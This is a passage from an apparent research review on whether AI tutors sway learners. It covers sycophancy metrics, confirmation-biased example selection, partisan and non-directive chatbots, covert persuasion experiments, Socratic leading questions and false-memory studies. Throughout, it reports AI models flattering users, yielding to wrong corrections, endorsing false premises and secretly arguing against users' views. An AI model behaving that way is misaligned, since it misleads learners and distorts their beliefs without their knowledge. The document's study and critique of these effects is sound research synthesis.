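d′ = z(share of times the model gives in when the user is right) − z(share of times it gives in when the user is wrong)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A tutor that gives in to 90% of users who are right and 80% of users who are wrong has a d′ of 1.28 − 0.84, or 0.44. A tutor that gives in to 60% and 10% has a d′ of 0.25 + 1.28, or 1.53. The second tutor misses more valid corrections but is much better at telling the two kinds of user apart. A tutor that always or never gives in does no better than chance at this.

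The seven models differed widely. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, gave in at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 gave in to wrong users at most 25% of the time and had sensitivities between 1.5 and 1.8. This suggests that newer models can be much better at resisting wrong users, though Basta and colleagues did not test them as tutors. More forceful wording made little difference. When users cited a textbook that the models could not look up, five of the seven gave in more often and four of them became worse at telling right users from wrong ones.

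The method is harder to apply to contested questions, where nobody can sort users into right and wrong. It also leaves out reasons, so it tests how models respond to pressure, not how well they weigh an argument. But a teacher could compare two conversations on gun laws, one where a student rebuts the tutor's objection and another where a student only repeats that she disagrees. If the tutor praises both students equally, it is not responding to their reasoning.

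### Does agreement make people surer?

A tutor that gives in does little harm if the learner ignores it. Batista and Griffiths argue that even a perfectly rational learner would be misled if she mistook the tutor's examples for a fair sample. They test this with a version of a well-known puzzle in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Many people guess something like "even numbers going up by two", when the rule is just "even numbers".

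Suppose a player thinks these two rules are equally likely. Suppose also that 10 sequences fit "going up by two" and 1,000 fit "even numbers". She tells the chatbot she guesses "going up by two", and it shows her 8-10-12. A random draw would produce that sequence one time in 10 under her rule and one time in 1,000 under the other. If she treats the example as a random draw, it is a hundred times more likely under her guess, so her confidence should rise from 50% to about 99%. Her arithmetic is correct, but the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because it fitted her guess. If it had drawn a sequence at random from the true rule, "even numbers", the sequence would have contradicted her guess 99 times out of 100.

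Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. If a chatbot always draws its examples from the rule a player proposes, each player grows more certain of her own guess, while the share of players who favour each rule stays the same on average. This happens whenever players assume that the examples come from the world rather than from their own guess, even if they have no bias or vanity.

In the experiment, 557 people played three rounds with GPT-5.1, stating a guess and their confidence in it in each round. The researchers varied how the model chose its next sequence.

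| How the model chose sequences | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points on a 0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To break the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| As it liked, with no special instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The unmodified model did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm. Another group used a model that praised them heavily but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of that group found the rule. The main problem therefore seems to have been the choice of examples rather than the praise.

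Oddly, random sequences worked better than ones chosen to prove the player wrong. Perhaps a sequence such as 2-8-14 rules out "going up by two" but still suggests that the numbers must rise in equal steps. A tutor's counterargument can fail in the same way if it refutes one detail of the student's claim but leaves a deeper assumption unchallenged.

The comparison between random sequences and the unmodified model is striking, but it was exploratory, and more people in the random group left before giving a final rating. The difference in discovery between confirming and disconfirming sequences could have been due to chance. Batista and Griffiths also point out that a number puzzle is abstract and low-stakes. People have firmer opinions about gun laws and have usually heard the other side from someone besides the chatbot.

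The main evidence on politics is *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025). Its three experiments covered 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots made them less extreme and less certain. One-sided facts accounted for the effect on attitudes, and validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

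In these experiments, chatbots that were more sycophantic than usual hardened people's views. But Conlon and Schwardmann, who discuss the same experiments, report that standard models had no effect on political attitudes. The study is therefore better evidence of what a badly designed tutor could do than of what ordinary chatbots do.

Naveed and Fain found something similar when they asked 200 people to talk with a chatbot about content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. People changed their ratings in about 37% of the discussions, and the chatbot's level of sycophancy made no reliable difference to how often. It may have affected people's confidence, which fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first chatbot and 3.6% of those with the unmodified chatbot. With roughly 50 people per chatbot, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on opinions.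 Sycophancy also did not predict opinion change in another experiment, which used a voice chatbot.

The accuracy-first model also moved people toward disagreeing with the policies, compared with the unmodified model. If most participants began in favour, ordinary pushback would produce that result even if the model had no bias against the policies. Likewise, a tutor that is good at raising objections could shift a class of mostly supporters toward opposition, and a teacher who saw only the class average might suspect political bias.

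Cheng and colleagues found a larger effect on personal disputes. People who discussed a conflict with the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who used the other model. However, the experiment had no comparison group that made up its mind without AI, so the gap could mean that endorsement made people surer, that the other model made them less sure, or both.

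### A sycophantic model that narrowed disagreement

Conlon and Schwardmann included such a group. They recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30 that economists often study. For example, participants decided how much of $3 to give to a stranger, forecast a company's earnings, or rated a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly had them decide at once, talk for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or talk with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o.

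The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning, and it tended to agree and flatter in all 30 tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers how such a chatbot would affect people's choices, and 82% expected it to drive people with opposite leanings further apart.

With AI, people leaning toward a higher answer came down by 0.11 standard deviations on average, and people leaning toward a lower one came up by 0.10. The gap between the two groups shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap without AI. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the effect did not differ reliably between moral and other tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer.

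Their explanation is that people learned something from the chatbot despite its slant. When 62% of the points in a reply favour the user, quite a few still do not, and some of those will be new. Choices converged more when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing points and when it stated more facts. In tasks with a correct answer, people who used it were also more accurate. The length of the chat and the number of questions the chatbot asked made no detectable difference. These are only correlations, but they fit the idea that the content of the chatbot's replies influenced people's choices.

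Conlon and Schwardmann add that users may expect flattery and discount it. Someone who usually hears five points in her favour and three against will not be much encouraged by hearing the same again. If she hears only four in her favour, she may take it as a warning. On this account, the sycophancy a user expects has no net effect, but a model that is more sycophantic than she expects can mislead her.

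The second chatbot was instructed to boost people's confidence. The share of supporting points rose to 77%, and the convergence fell to 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. So sycophancy does push people apart, but even this chatbot did not leave them further apart than people who had used no AI.

These results conflict with the number puzzle less than they first appear to. GPT-5.1 tended to show players examples that fitted their guess, so they saw little that could have corrected them, while the advice chatbot kept raising points on the other side. In both cases, and in Rathje and colleagues' finding about one-sided facts, what the model showed people seems to have mattered more than how warm its tone was.

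An AI tutor may still not bring a divided class closer together. Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had probably never thought about their task before, and they had formed their leanings minutes earlier. A student's view on gun laws may be tied to her family, her town or the party she supports. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy could have stronger effects where people's identities are involved, and cite the work on politics and personal conflict as a sign of this.

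Learners may also be worse at discounting flattery. Choices converged less among people who used AI less than once a week, as one would expect if discounting takes practice. And if people do see through sycophancy, it is strange that Rathje and colleagues' participants thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased. People might discount flattery without being able to say that they are doing so, but a 13-year-old with her first AI tutor is probably less likely to do this.

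Practice with a sycophantic AI may not make people humbler either. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week study in which people discussed personal dilemmas with such an AI. Their intellectual humility did not increase, even though the conversations felt good at the time.

A lesson in argument also differs from a request for advice. Someone deciding how to invest wants to know the drawbacks, so a helpful chatbot will mention some, but a student who asks for help with a persuasive essay wants one side's case. If the tutor provides only that, the student may get something closer to the matching examples in the number puzzle than to the mixed advice that brought the views of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants closer together.

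## Does a chatbot with no assigned opinion still move people?

A sycophantic tutor pushes supporters and opponents of stricter gun laws in different directions, but a model's own leanings would push both groups the same way. The student with the gun-law essay might change her mind because of the facts her tutor happened to bring up, even if it never flattered her or gave an opinion on gun laws.

### Where a model's leanings come from

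A model could pick up political leanings from its training text or from the raters in post-training. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two sources in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They tested three open models, using a version of each from before post-training and one from after, on policy questions from large surveys of American voters.

Answers to the 2022 survey were placed on a scale where strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4. Before post-training, two of the models scored near the political centre and the third, a version of Llama, scored −1.7. After post-training, all three scored about −2.75, near the strong Democrats' average. The same thing happened with the 2024 survey.

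Post-training therefore seems to add most of the political leaning, at least in these models, though Llama had some already. The versions without post-training averaged near the centre because they gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, not because their answers were moderate.

A model's overall leaning is also a poor guide to how it leans in any single lesson. Aldahoul and colleagues asked more than 40 models the survey questions. On healthcare and climate, most models were to the left of the average strong Democrat, but on gun control, most fell between strong Democrats and strong Republicans.

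### Leaning without stating an opinion

Few students ask a tutor how it would vote, so a model's survey answers are weak evidence of what students would read. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore collected 1,019 of people's political conversations with older versions of ChatGPT and put the same opening questions to five newer models. Three other language models classified each reply as liberal, conservative or neutral.

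The judges rated most replies neutral, from 64% for Mistral Large 3 to 81% for the original ChatGPT. Every model gave more liberal replies than conservative ones, by 6 percentage points for ChatGPT and 23.5 for Mistral. The judges agreed with each other only moderately, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

Even a reply that states no opinion has to start somewhere. If the student asks what happens when a country tightens its gun laws, the tutor can start with deaths prevented or with people who can no longer defend themselves. Both points may be true, but she will probably build her paragraph around whichever comes first.

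An experiment in *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, by Fisher, Feng and colleagues, shows how much a chatbot's emphasis can influence people. The researchers asked 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to imagine being a mayor and divide leftover money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans. Each person then discussed the plan with GPT-3.5, which the researchers had secretly told to answer as a strong partisan of one side or as a neutral American.

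The partisan versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one, such as appeals to values and authority, but focused on different topics, such as security for the conservative version and fairness for the liberal one. People changed their budgets to match. On average, Democrats who talked with the conservative version cut education funding by 5.7%, and Republicans who talked with the liberal version cut public safety funding by 6.6%.

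Nobody would give a tutor instructions like these, which included responding as a "radical right U.S. Republican". To find out what an ordinary tutor might do, researchers need a non-directive condition, in which people talk with a model that hasn't been told to defend a position.

### Ten minutes of talk about feminism

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). They then randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while the fourth recorded a short statement of their views instead. Everyone then answered the question again.

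One version of the model had no assigned position. A second had instructions to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, and a third that it had gone too far, each for as long as the position was tenable. None had instructions to persuade anyone.

| | No assigned position | "Not far enough" | "Too far" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift compared with no conversation | 0.37 points toward "not far enough" | 0.96 points toward "not far enough" | 0.38 points toward "too far" |
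| Conversations where the model brought in new evidence | 73% | 98% | 88% |
| Conversations where it engaged with the person's own reasons | 74% | 85% | 52% |
| Conversations coded as sycophantic | 98% | 87% | 87% |

The model with no assigned position moved people about as far as the one that defended "too far", in the opposite direction. The shift was small, but the group as a whole moved in one direction.

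People who began nearer to "too far" moved more. Each extra point in that direction was associated with about 0.12 points more movement, so two people who started six points apart would end up roughly 0.7 points closer together than if neither had talked to the model. They would converge only because the person who started nearer to "too far" did most of the moving.

Frantzi and colleagues also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, code the transcripts for six techniques: praising the person's insight, introducing evidence, asking questions that assume a premise, hedging, changing the subject, and reframing what the person said. On a test set of 19 transcripts, its codes matched a human coder's about 92% of the time. Praise and reframing appeared in nearly every conversation, regardless of the chatbot's instructions.

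The two assigned positions differed far more in how well the model argued for them. When it defended the view that feminism had gone too far, it hedged in 89% of conversations and changed the subject in 55%. In the other two groups, it hedged in at most 66% and changed the subject in at most 27%. It engaged with the reasons of 92% of the people who agreed with that view, but only 24% of those who disagreed.

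This matters for any tutor that plays the opponent. If a teacher asks it to argue against every student's draft, it may answer the points made by half the class but hedge and change the subject with the other half. The second group would get less practice, even though the instructions would look fair.

Frantzi and colleagues suspect that the model argued better for the position closer to its own leaning. A simpler explanation they mention is that there are fewer good, widely accepted arguments for "too far". Their data can't show which explanation is right, so some of the shift may have been learning rather than steering.

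The study has other limits. It covered one question and one model, which OpenAI has since retired, and it measured opinions only right after the conversation. People may also have shifted toward the answer that felt more socially acceptable. The comparison group spoke only briefly, so some of the effect might have come from talking for ten minutes with anyone. A group that discussed feminism with a stranger would have helped rule this out.

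### What people notice

Frantzi and colleagues found no link between sycophancy and opinion change, but their study could easily have missed a modest effect. About nine in ten conversations were coded as sycophantic, which left few others to compare them with. The estimate was close to zero, but its margin of error was about half a point either way, which is larger than the shift the non-directive model produced.

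People whose model was sycophantic did feel that it agreed with them more, enjoy the conversation more and find it more persuasive. Yet they rated the three versions as about equally persuasive, though one had moved opinion two and a half times as far as the others. If schools check a tutor by asking students whether it influenced them, the answers may mostly reflect how pleasant the students found it.

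Noticing a slant may not help much either. In the budget experiment, around two-thirds of the people with a partisan model correctly said it was biased, but it seemed to affect them about as much as it affected everyone else. Fisher and colleagues warn that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference. People who said they knew more about AI than most were less affected on some measures, though self-reports are a rough guide to what people know.

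### A larger study that found no effect

An experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues seems to contradict Frantzi's. They asked 1,523 Americans about proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, participants either decided immediately or first had a three-minute text chat. Some chatted with models instructed to argue one side. Others chatted with the same models, told only to stay on topic and behave naturally. The researchers had picked these models for being the most liberal or most conservative on that topic. A last group chatted with a model told to present both sides.

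The natural conversations had no detectable effect, with an estimate of −0.2 percentage points. This result was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect that the researchers had said in advance they would consider meaningful. The balanced model also had no detectable effect, but people who talked with a model that argued a side became more likely to support that side, by 10.6 points more than people in the natural conversations.

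The British and American experiments measured different things, which may explain why chatbots with no assigned opinion look slanted in the first and harmless in the second. In the American experiment, Aldahoul and colleagues asked people only whether they supported or opposed a proposal, while the British experiment used a scale. If opinions were spread evenly along that scale and everyone moved 0.37 points in the same direction, only three or four people in a hundred would cross the middle, and a support-or-oppose question would miss the change in everyone else. The American conversations were also less than a third as long as the British ones, and some participants typed nothing during the three minutes.

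The choice of topic may matter even more. Most Americans know where their party stands on gun control and taxes, and have heard the arguments many times. In a separate task, Fisher and colleagues used obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. On the topics that liberals usually favour, their supposedly neutral model moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. That experiment had no group without a chatbot, so people may have moved simply because they had learned what the topic was.

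The evidence on another neutral chatbot is even less certain. In Wise, Zhou and colleagues' *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), people who discussed military spending with it lowered their preferred level by an average of 0.25 points on an eight-point scale. The change was not statistically reliable, and this study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

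The two main studies can therefore both be right. A model with no assigned opinion probably has a small effect that depends on the model, the topic and how much people already know. The American result is the better guide to familiar partisan issues, since it covers four topics and many models. A teacher who chooses a question that is new to the whole class, so that no student has a head start, may be choosing the kind of question on which the tutor has the most influence.

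### Does presenting both sides solve the problem?

An American experiment gives some support to the idea that a balanced tutor can avoid steering students. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 students discuss whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. One chatbot gave an argument for and an argument against whatever the student said, a second always disagreed, and a third always agreed.

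After at least five rounds of discussion, 31% of the students with the balanced chatbot had changed their position, compared with 59% with the opposing chatbot and 33% with the agreeing one. The difference between the balanced and opposing groups was statistically reliable. The paper's summary says the difference between the opposing and agreeing groups was also reliable, but it was not.

The 31% does not prove that even a balanced chatbot moves people. The study had no group without a chatbot, and it counted a move from "agree" to "not sure" as a change. Some students would have wavered anyway. The figures also don't give the direction of the changes, so as many students could have moved one way as the other.

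The opposing chatbot is closer to what many teachers of argument would want. Students often described its reasoning as strong and said it made them reconsider, but they trusted it less than the other two chatbots. In a later discussion with a person who disagreed with them, students who had used the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of their turns, compared with 31% for those who had used the opposing one. A tutor might therefore affect how students treat each other's arguments as well as what they conclude.

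All three chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old. The study is little more than a reason to test balanced tutors more carefully.

### How far deliberate persuasion can go

Experiments in which a chatbot tries to persuade people give a rough upper limit for these effects. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people in Britain discussed policies with a human or an AI trying to persuade them. The AI raised agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid research.

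Converted to a 100-point scale, the shift in people's views was about 4 points for Frantzi's non-directive model and about 4 and 10 points for the two models with assigned positions. The comparison is loose because the topics, models and people all differ, but it suggests that a model with no instructions can have roughly a third of the effect of one built to persuade, at least on a topic where it already favors one side.

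The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to have come from how much information it gave. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A tutor that asks short questions might therefore move students less than one that explains at length. None of these experiments tested that, and Frantzi's model moved people despite a tight limit on the length of its replies.

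*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Conversation was also 41% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. A smaller study in Hebrew, Havin and Kleinman's *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), found no such advantage. People changed about 19% of their answers after chatting with a bot and 18% after reading a paragraph it had written.

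### From one conversation to a term of lessons

A student may use the same tutor every week for months, so small shifts might add up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, come closest to testing this. They built a chatbot for everyday use and gave it to 3,160 American voters. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against their user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

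Eight weeks of using a chatbot with no assigned opinion moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, though there was a very small shift on a finer scale. At the end of the study, another group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, which moved support by 21 points.

Despite the researchers' efforts to create openings, the covert chatbot never mentioned a basic income to 40% of the people it was meant to persuade. When it did, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. More mentions did not make it more persuasive, and the weekly surveys showed no sign of an effect building up. People also rated this chatbot as slightly more biased and were less keen to go on using it.

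These results are reassuring about a tutor that lets slip a political remark during a chemistry lesson. They are less reassuring about lessons in argument, where the teacher chooses the question and every student has to discuss it at length. The covert chatbot was limited by having few openings, but a tutor in these lessons would have many.

Velez and colleagues also ran a smaller test that was much closer to a lesson. In the third week, before the main experiment began, they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to give a more positive view, and for the rest it gave a balanced account of the pros and cons. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and 0.10 of that remained three weeks later, when a real class would have moved on to another topic. The initial effect of this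 one assigned conversation with a familiar assistant was about five times that of eight weeks of passing remarks.

That slant was deliberate, and an ordinary tutor's would probably be weaker. If Frantzi's shift of 0.37 points faded at the rate Hackenburg's team measured, about 0.15 points would be left after a month. That would be too small to notice among one student's ordinary week-to-week changes of opinion, but it would push in the same direction in every class that uses the same model.

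The effect over a term is much harder to predict. Twelve lessons on twelve questions might produce twelve small shifts in the same political direction, which could matter more than one larger shift on a single issue. But a second lesson on gun laws may only repeat facts from the first, and students also hear from teachers, parents and each other. They might learn to discount the tutor, or come to trust it more. None of these experiments measured learners' opinions before and after a course with a tutor that had no assigned opinion, and all of them studied adults. A 14-year-old meeting an issue for the first time has fewer settled views for a tutor to overcome.

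## Can a tutor lead a learner by asking questions alone?

A tutor could try to avoid steering by offering no facts or opinions. In Socratic tutoring, the tutor teaches mainly through questions, asking the learner to state, support and test a claim. A learner who hears only questions seems to reach her conclusion by herself. About 2,400 years ago, Plato described a geometry lesson taught through questions, and readers have argued ever since about whether learners taught this way really reach their own conclusions.

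### "Merely asking"

The lesson is in the *Meno*, a dialogue that W. R. M. Lamb translated for *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1924). Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long and an area of four square feet. He asks an uneducated slave how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The slave says they would be twice as long. Socrates draws that square, and the slave sees that it contains four copies of the first, so its area is sixteen square feet, not eight. The slave then tries three feet, which gives nine, and admits that he doesn't know.

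Socrates puts four of the original squares together and draws a diagonal across each, so that the diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. The tilted square contains half of each original square, so its area is eight square feet. The side they were looking for is therefore the diagonal of the original square.

Socrates tells the slave's owner, Meno, that he is "not teaching the boy anything, but merely asking him each time". He invites Meno to catch him teaching, and many readers think he does teach. Most of the questions need only a yes, and the slave never suggests the diagonal. Socrates introduces this answer himself, as Stone (2010) points out in *On the Teaching of Virtue in Plato's Meno*. Stone thinks Socrates teaches with leading questions, as mathematics teachers still do. The scholar Roslyn Weiss, whom Stone cites, calls the demonstration a "farce".

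The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato*, an entry on the dialogue, accepts that Socrates asks the slave leading questions, including one that contains the answer, but gives more weight to the slave's own reasoning. Socrates helps him see that the answer follows from things he already believed, and nobody can simply hand him that understanding. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare treat a similar point, that the slave answered from his own opinions, as a premise of Socrates' argument. The slave's mistakes support this, since someone who was only agreeing would be unlikely to give two wrong answers and then decline to guess again.

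Both readings can be right about geometry, where Socrates can supply an answer and the slave can still check it. Just before the slave says "three feet", Socrates gets him to agree that the side must be longer than two feet and shorter than four. Three is the obvious number to pick, but the true length is about 2.83. Socrates led him to the mistake, but the slave could see it was wrong by counting squares. A student whose tutor has led her to a mistaken view of gun laws has no equally direct way to find the mistake. She can check whether a conclusion follows from what she believes, but it is harder to tell whether the tutor avoided a consideration on the other side.

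Marshall (2019), in *Socrates' defensible devices in Plato's Meno*, offers another defence of leading questions. Critics complain that Socrates hands people finished arguments to agree with, but Marshall replies that these arguments can be starting points for inquiry. Late in the dialogue, Socrates leads Meno to several conclusions and then leaves him to defend them to Anytus, an angry politician who rejects much of what Socrates has said. A teacher could likewise lead a student to an argument and then let the class attack it. But this defence works only if someone does attack the argument, and a student working alone with an AI tutor may log off before that happens.

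### How questions carry content

A leading question presupposes a premise or points to the answer the asker expects. A series of questions can also lead a learner even when no single question in it does. A tutor might ask the pairs of questions below about the student's gun-law essay, which uses as evidence a neighbouring country where gun deaths fell after the law changed.

| What does the leading | More open question | More leading question |
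|---|---|---|
| A presupposed premise | What happened to gun deaths after the neighbouring country changed its law? | Why did the neighbouring country's law save so many lives? |
| The choice of claim to probe | Which step of your argument are you least sure of? | How do you know that the law caused the fall? |
| The order of questions | What should a government consider before it changes gun laws? | Before we come to deaths, what would careful gun owners lose? |
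| When the questioning stops | What would you still like to test before you decide? | Now that you've found a problem, how will you change your conclusion? |
| How the tutor receives an answer | You think the law would save lives. What is your evidence? | Exactly, it would save lives! What is your evidence? |

A teacher who read a tutor's questions one at a time would notice only some of the leading ones. If the tutor asks why a gun law worked, a student who answers that fewer people could buy handguns has accepted that it did work, though nobody has discussed whether it did. "How do you know that the law caused the fall?" is a good question, but it becomes leading if the tutor never asks the student's classmate, who opposes the law, how he knows that criminals would get guns anyway.

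The point at which a tutor stops asking questions is easy to miss in a transcript because stopping adds no text. If the tutor stops when the student first doubts her claim, she leaves doubting it, even if two more questions would have shown her a good reply to that doubt.

Learners may also read information into a question. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, proposed that people who hear a leading question assume the asker had evidence for it, and so treat the question itself as evidence. They were writing about questions that one person asks another in front of observers, but a student who reads "What would careful gun owners lose?" might similarly infer that they would lose something important, even though a language model can produce that question without any evidence.

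A questioner can probe unevenly without intending to. In *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, Snyder and Swann (1978) told people to find out whether someone was an extravert or, in other cases, an introvert, and had them choose interview questions. They tended to choose questions likely to turn up evidence for the trait they were testing for. An AI tutor whose instructions or training suggest that an essay is weak might probe it in the same way, though an experiment on people can't show that a model does.

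The German philosopher Leonard Nelson tried to remove the teacher's influence almost completely. In a 1922 lecture, published in English in *The Socratic Method* (1949), he complained that most of Socrates' questions were leading. Nelson asked his students no philosophical questions and answered none of theirs, leaving them to question each other. But he ignored questions that students asked too quietly or incoherently, and when he thought a question would be instructive, he kept the class on it by asking who had understood it.

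So even Nelson was selecting. His restraint also took a lot of time. One seminar spent a semester on the question "Is it not stupid to act morally?" and agreed only that the question made no sense as posed. His method would be even harder for an AI tutor to use with a single student, because there would be no classmates to ask the questions.

### Three objections to one

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates thought that confusion did the slave good, because someone who knows he is ignorant will want to find the answer. But a tutor that confuses only the students who hold one view can steer the class toward the other, even if every question is fair.

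Suppose the student is 60% confident that her country should tighten its gun laws. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Suppose also that each objection she can't answer multiplies the odds of the claim it attacks by 0.7. The tutor asks three questions that raise objections to tighter laws and one that raises an objection to leaving the laws alone, and she can't answer any of them. The last objection counts in favour of her claim, so it divides her odds by 0.7:

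1.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ÷ 0.7 = 0.735

Odds of 0.735 are a probability of 0.735 ÷ 1.735, or about 42%, so she has changed sides. If the tutor had raised one objection to each side, or three to each, she would still be at 60%. Every question was fair, and a teacher who checked them one at a time would find nothing to correct.

The effect on a whole class depends on where the extra objections fall. The table adds a classmate who starts 40% confident that the laws should be tighter.

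| Unanswered objections | Supporter, starting at 60% | Opponent, starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers to each side | 60% | 40% |
| Three to the student's own view, one to the other | 42% | 58% |
| Three to tighter laws, one to leaving them alone | 42% | 25% |

A tutor told to challenge every student could produce the second row, where the two students swap sides but their average stays at 50%. The third row could come from a tutor that finds objections to one policy more readily than to the other. Both students move against tighter laws, which is a directional shift.

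For simplicity, the arithmetic assumes that all the objections are equally strong, that none repeats another in different words, and that the student treats her failure to answer as evidence. The figure of 0.7 is invented, and with 0.9 she would end at about 55% instead of 42%. Real students also answer some objections. If she answered two of the three to her own claim, one would remain on each side and she would be back at 60%.

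She also ignores how the tutor chose its questions, much as players of the number puzzle treated sequences chosen to fit their guess as random. If she knew that the tutor always challenged a student's own view most, she should allow for that and change her view less. Raising the same number of objections to each side doesn't guarantee fairness, because three weak objections don't balance three good ones. The better-supported side may also face fewer good objections, so an unequal count doesn't prove steering.

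### What a presupposition does to memory

The best-known experiments on leading questions concern eyewitnesses. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. Estimates averaged 40.8 miles per hour when the question used the verb "smashed" for the collision, 34.0 when it used "hit", and 31.8 when it used "contacted".

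In a second experiment, 150 students watched a film of a crash, and some of them answered the question about speed. A week later, all of them said whether they had seen broken glass. There was none in the film, but 32% of students whose question used "smashed" remembered some, compared with 14% of those whose question used "hit" and 12% of those who had not been asked about speed. Loftus and Palmer suggest that people merge what they saw with information from a later question, and then can't separate the two.

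Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) applied this method to chatbots in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. They showed 200 people a silent video of a robbery and then asked most of them 25 questions, five of which were misleading. One was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", though they had come on foot. One group answered in an online survey, and a second answered a chatbot that went on to the next question after each answer. A third group answered a chatbot that used a language model to agree with each answer and elaborate on it.

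| How people met the misleading questions | False memories, as a share of the five misleading items |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 10.8% |
| In a survey | 21.6% |
| From a chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% |
| From a chatbot that also endorsed their answers | 36.4% |

The survey and the scripted chatbot did not differ reliably, so a chat window by itself may add little. The endorsing chatbot asked the same questions but did reliably worse than both, and its effect was just as large a week later. The effect was not due to tone alone, because the chatbot also restated the false detail and added to it. The result is still a reason to be wary of tutors that praise every answer, especially since a sycophantic tutor might confirm a premise that its own question introduced.

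These results apply best to tutoring when a question contains a factual premise. A student who has discussed why the neighbouring country's law saved so many lives may later remember that it did, as a fact she learned somewhere. The results are much weaker evidence about her opinion, because no one in either experiment was asked to judge a contested question. The witnesses had also seen a short film once and were often guessing, while a student can reread her essay, look up the figures and think about what she values.

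### Persuading people by asking

Research on deep canvassing deals more directly with opinions. Canvassers ask voters about their views and experiences without judging them, and share stories of their own. In 2020 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published three field experiments on it, with 6,869 American voters. In one, conversations that used arguments alone did not change attitudes towards unauthorized immigrants. Adding an exchange of stories to the same conversations made people slightly less hostile, and the effect lasted at least four months.

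Asking and listening can therefore be part of effective persuasion. But the experiments don't show what questions do alone, because the canvassers were trying to persuade people and also told stories. An AI tutor also has no personal experiences to tell stories about.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* compared language models told to use particular strategies with models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing did significantly worse than the bare instruction. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the bare instruction. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

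This fits the idea that a tutor that only asks questions would change opinions less than one that explains. It doesn't test that idea, because all of the models were trying to persuade and none was instructed to only ask questions.

Tests of whether a tutor steers students may need to measure actions as well as opinions. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), models tried to get British adults to sign real petitions. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but of the eight strategies tested, it raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Commitment escalation, which tries to build on people's earlier commitments, raised it by 20.6. All eight raised signing, and the differences between them were modest. Still, a tutor that gives few facts could leave a student's stated opinion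 unchanged but affect what she does about the issue. A long series of questions that each get a small "yes" looks a little like commitment escalation, though none of the models in this experiment used questions alone.

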